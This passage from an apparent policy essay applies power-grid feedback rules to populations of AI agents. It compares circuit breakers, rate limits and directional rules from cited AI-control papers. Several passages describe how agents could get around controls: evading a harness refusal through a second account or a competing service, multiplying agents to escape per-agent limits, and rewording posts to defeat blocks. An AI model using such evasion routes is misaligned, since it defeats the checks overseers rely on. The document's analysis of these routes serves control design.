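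The opposite problem, plants disconnecting at low frequency, came closer to runaway feedback. Wind farms, biomass plants and other generators with a total capacity of 27 GW would disconnect if the frequency fell to 49.5 Hz, when the grid was already short of power. Since 2015, the ordinance has required settings that keep these plants connected between 47.5 and 50.2 Hz, with some exceptions. This is almost a pure direction-restricted rule, since plants may not worsen a shortage by switching off but do not have to produce more. Unlike the staggered cut-offs, it also does not require calculating how much each plant should contribute.

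AI agents would be much easier to retrofit than solar panels because a single software update can reach all of them, but that update could also give them all the same threshold.

### Proposals for AI agents

Most proposals for populations of AI agents slow or stop activity regardless of its direction. The most detailed circuit breakers are in *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper on how a large group of limited agents could together become as capable as a single very advanced AI. The paper proposes that such agents trade services inside a controlled market, with automatic safeguards triggered by warning signs such as a sudden rise in transactions, one group taking an unusual share of resources, or agents creating new tools unusually fast.

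The tiered response starts with higher transaction costs or rate limits for particular agents or parts of the market, and can go as far as a pause in all non-essential activity. Activity resumes fully once overseers have classified the problem and, if necessary, contained it.

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends hard limits on how fast each agent acts, how often it uses tools and how many resources it consumes. It also discusses monitoring whole populations, for example by mapping which agents influence which others, but the infrastructure to do this across the open internet does not yet exist. *The CASE Framework* (Telukunta, Lilis and Baron, 2026) reviewed 22 tools for managing agents and found none that fully covered the collective behaviour of interacting agents.

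| Proposal | Source | What it does | Does it restrict direction? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate limits and higher transaction costs | Tomašev and colleagues | Slows particular agents or parts of the market | No |
| System-wide pause | Tomašev and colleagues | Stops all non-essential activity | No |
| Small tax on every interaction | Tomašev and colleagues | Discourages all interactions equally | No |
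| Fee for adding redundant data to a shared database | Tomašev and colleagues | Makes harmful additions cost more than useful ones | Partly, through the price |
| Disabling high-risk tools in an emergency | Tomašev and colleagues | Blocks one type of action | Only if that action always amplifies the problem |
| Limits on each agent's speed and resources | *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* | Slows or stops one agent | No |
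| Population-level monitoring | *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* | Detects dangerous patterns | No, it only supplies information |

Slowing every interaction gives people more time to step in but does not by itself reduce the loop gain. A rate limit can also block helpful actions. For example, an agent that has flooded a service with requests may need to send thousands of cancellations, and a limit on its total actions would delay them.

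Some of the warning signs could support a directional rule instead. If one group of agents held 30 percent of a market's computing power and the threshold was 25 percent, the rule could block the group's requests for more but let it release what it had. Other agents would be unaffected. A sudden rise in transactions would be a much worse trigger, because it does not show whether the agents are causing a problem or fixing one.

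These measures also need someone with the authority to apply them, such as the operator of a closed market. Nobody has that authority over the open internet, where owners can also easily evade limits on individual agents by creating more of them. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* gives the example of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, where security researchers could trace more than 1.5 million agents to about 17,000 people. Those people had an average of 88 agents each, so a per-agent limit would have given them an average of 88 allowances each.

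Darius and colleagues focus more on risks than on rules. In their electricity scenario, a favourable weather forecast leads trading agents to buy power, other agents buy because the price is rising, and news reports about the rise attract still more buyers. Contrarian agents dampen the movement by selling when prices look too high and buying when they look too low. But nothing obliges contrarians to trade, and Darius and colleagues expect repeated bubbles when contrarians share the market with trend-followers and manipulators. They reasoned through this scenario without simulating it, so they identify a possible danger but do not estimate its likelihood.

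### Applying the definition to three populations

| Population | Aggregate state | Dampening action | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents retrying a failing service | Requests reaching the service each second | Waiting longer or cancelling a request | Agents may all move to the same alternative |
| Agents scheduling electricity use | Grid frequency | In a shortage, stopping or postponing a device | Too many agents may respond at once |
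| Agents reposting content | Reposts of an item each hour | Holding back or deleting a repost | Nobody knows the right level |

#### Retrying a failing service

The first population consists of agents that retry failed requests to a shared service, which can cause congestion like that caused by retransmissions on the internet in the 1980s. Suppose a service can answer 1,000 requests a second and normally receives 900. It fails for 20 seconds, leaving 18,000 agents waiting, each retrying every second. If refusing a request takes 1 percent as much work as answering one, refusals use about 18 percent of the service's capacity when it comes back, leaving enough to answer only about 820 requests a second. Since 900 new requests arrive each second, the backlog grows even though the original fault is gone.

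A rule could forbid agents to retry until the service signals that it has room. If the service admitted agents at the rate it could handle, it would clear the backlog in three minutes. Agents could also follow a version of TCP's rule and double their waiting time after each failure. After five doublings, an agent that started with a one-second wait would retry every 32 seconds, and the 18,000 agents would send only about 560 retries a second. Each wait should be partly random so that the agents do not all retry at the same moment.

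The harness around the model can enforce this restriction, but a capable agent may try to get around a refusal by using a second account or a competing service. Agents that run on the same model may all choose the same alternative and overload it too. The harness would therefore have to limit all attempts at the same task, whichever account or service the agent uses.

#### Scheduling electricity use

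A direction test is easiest to apply to agents that manage household electricity, because the grid's target frequency is known and a device can measure the current frequency at its own socket. During a shortage, a rule could stop agents from starting flexible devices, such as washing machines and car chargers, but still let them switch devices off.

Home chargers could repeat the 50.2 Hz problem when a restriction ends and all the postponed charging begins at once. If each charger draws 7 kilowatts, about 430,000 of them starting or stopping together would use up the whole 3 GW reserve. The German remedies should work here too, so agents should change their consumption gradually or at different grid frequencies, and restart at different times.

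The home agents that Darius and colleagues describe also respond to prices, so a cheap hour could start many devices at once even when the frequency is normal. Charging cars during a national surplus helps to steady the frequency but may overload the cable in one street. As with linked financial markets, a rule has to specify which state takes priority. Here the load on the local cable probably should, because an overload could cut off the whole street.

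#### Reposting content

Reposting is the hardest case because it lacks a reference level. A platform can count how often agents repost an item, and could block further reposts above a threshold. But an earthquake warning should spread as fast as possible, while a false rumour should not spread at all, and the platform cannot tell them apart from the count alone. It could instead track how many people believe a false claim, but then it would have to measure belief and decide what is false.

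The direction of an action is also uncertain. Darius and colleagues give the example of a misinterpreted study about measles vaccination. Heated discussion can push such a story higher in people's feeds, so an agent that posts an objection may spread the claim further. Corrections from outside may fail to persuade the group that believes the claim. Switching off the ranking system might not be enough either, because Darius and colleagues cite an experiment in which a social network made up entirely of AI agents formed opposing echo chambers without a recommendation system.

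Agents could also get around a block by rewording the item, since a language model can easily write a thousand versions of the same claim. The platform would have to recognise all of them without blocking genuine corrections.

A limit on how often each owner's agents may repost anything seems more practical than a direction-restricted rule. The platform would need a reliable way to link agents to their owners, and the limit would slow true warnings as well as false rumours. But the platform would not have to judge what is true, and people could still pass on urgent warnings themselves.
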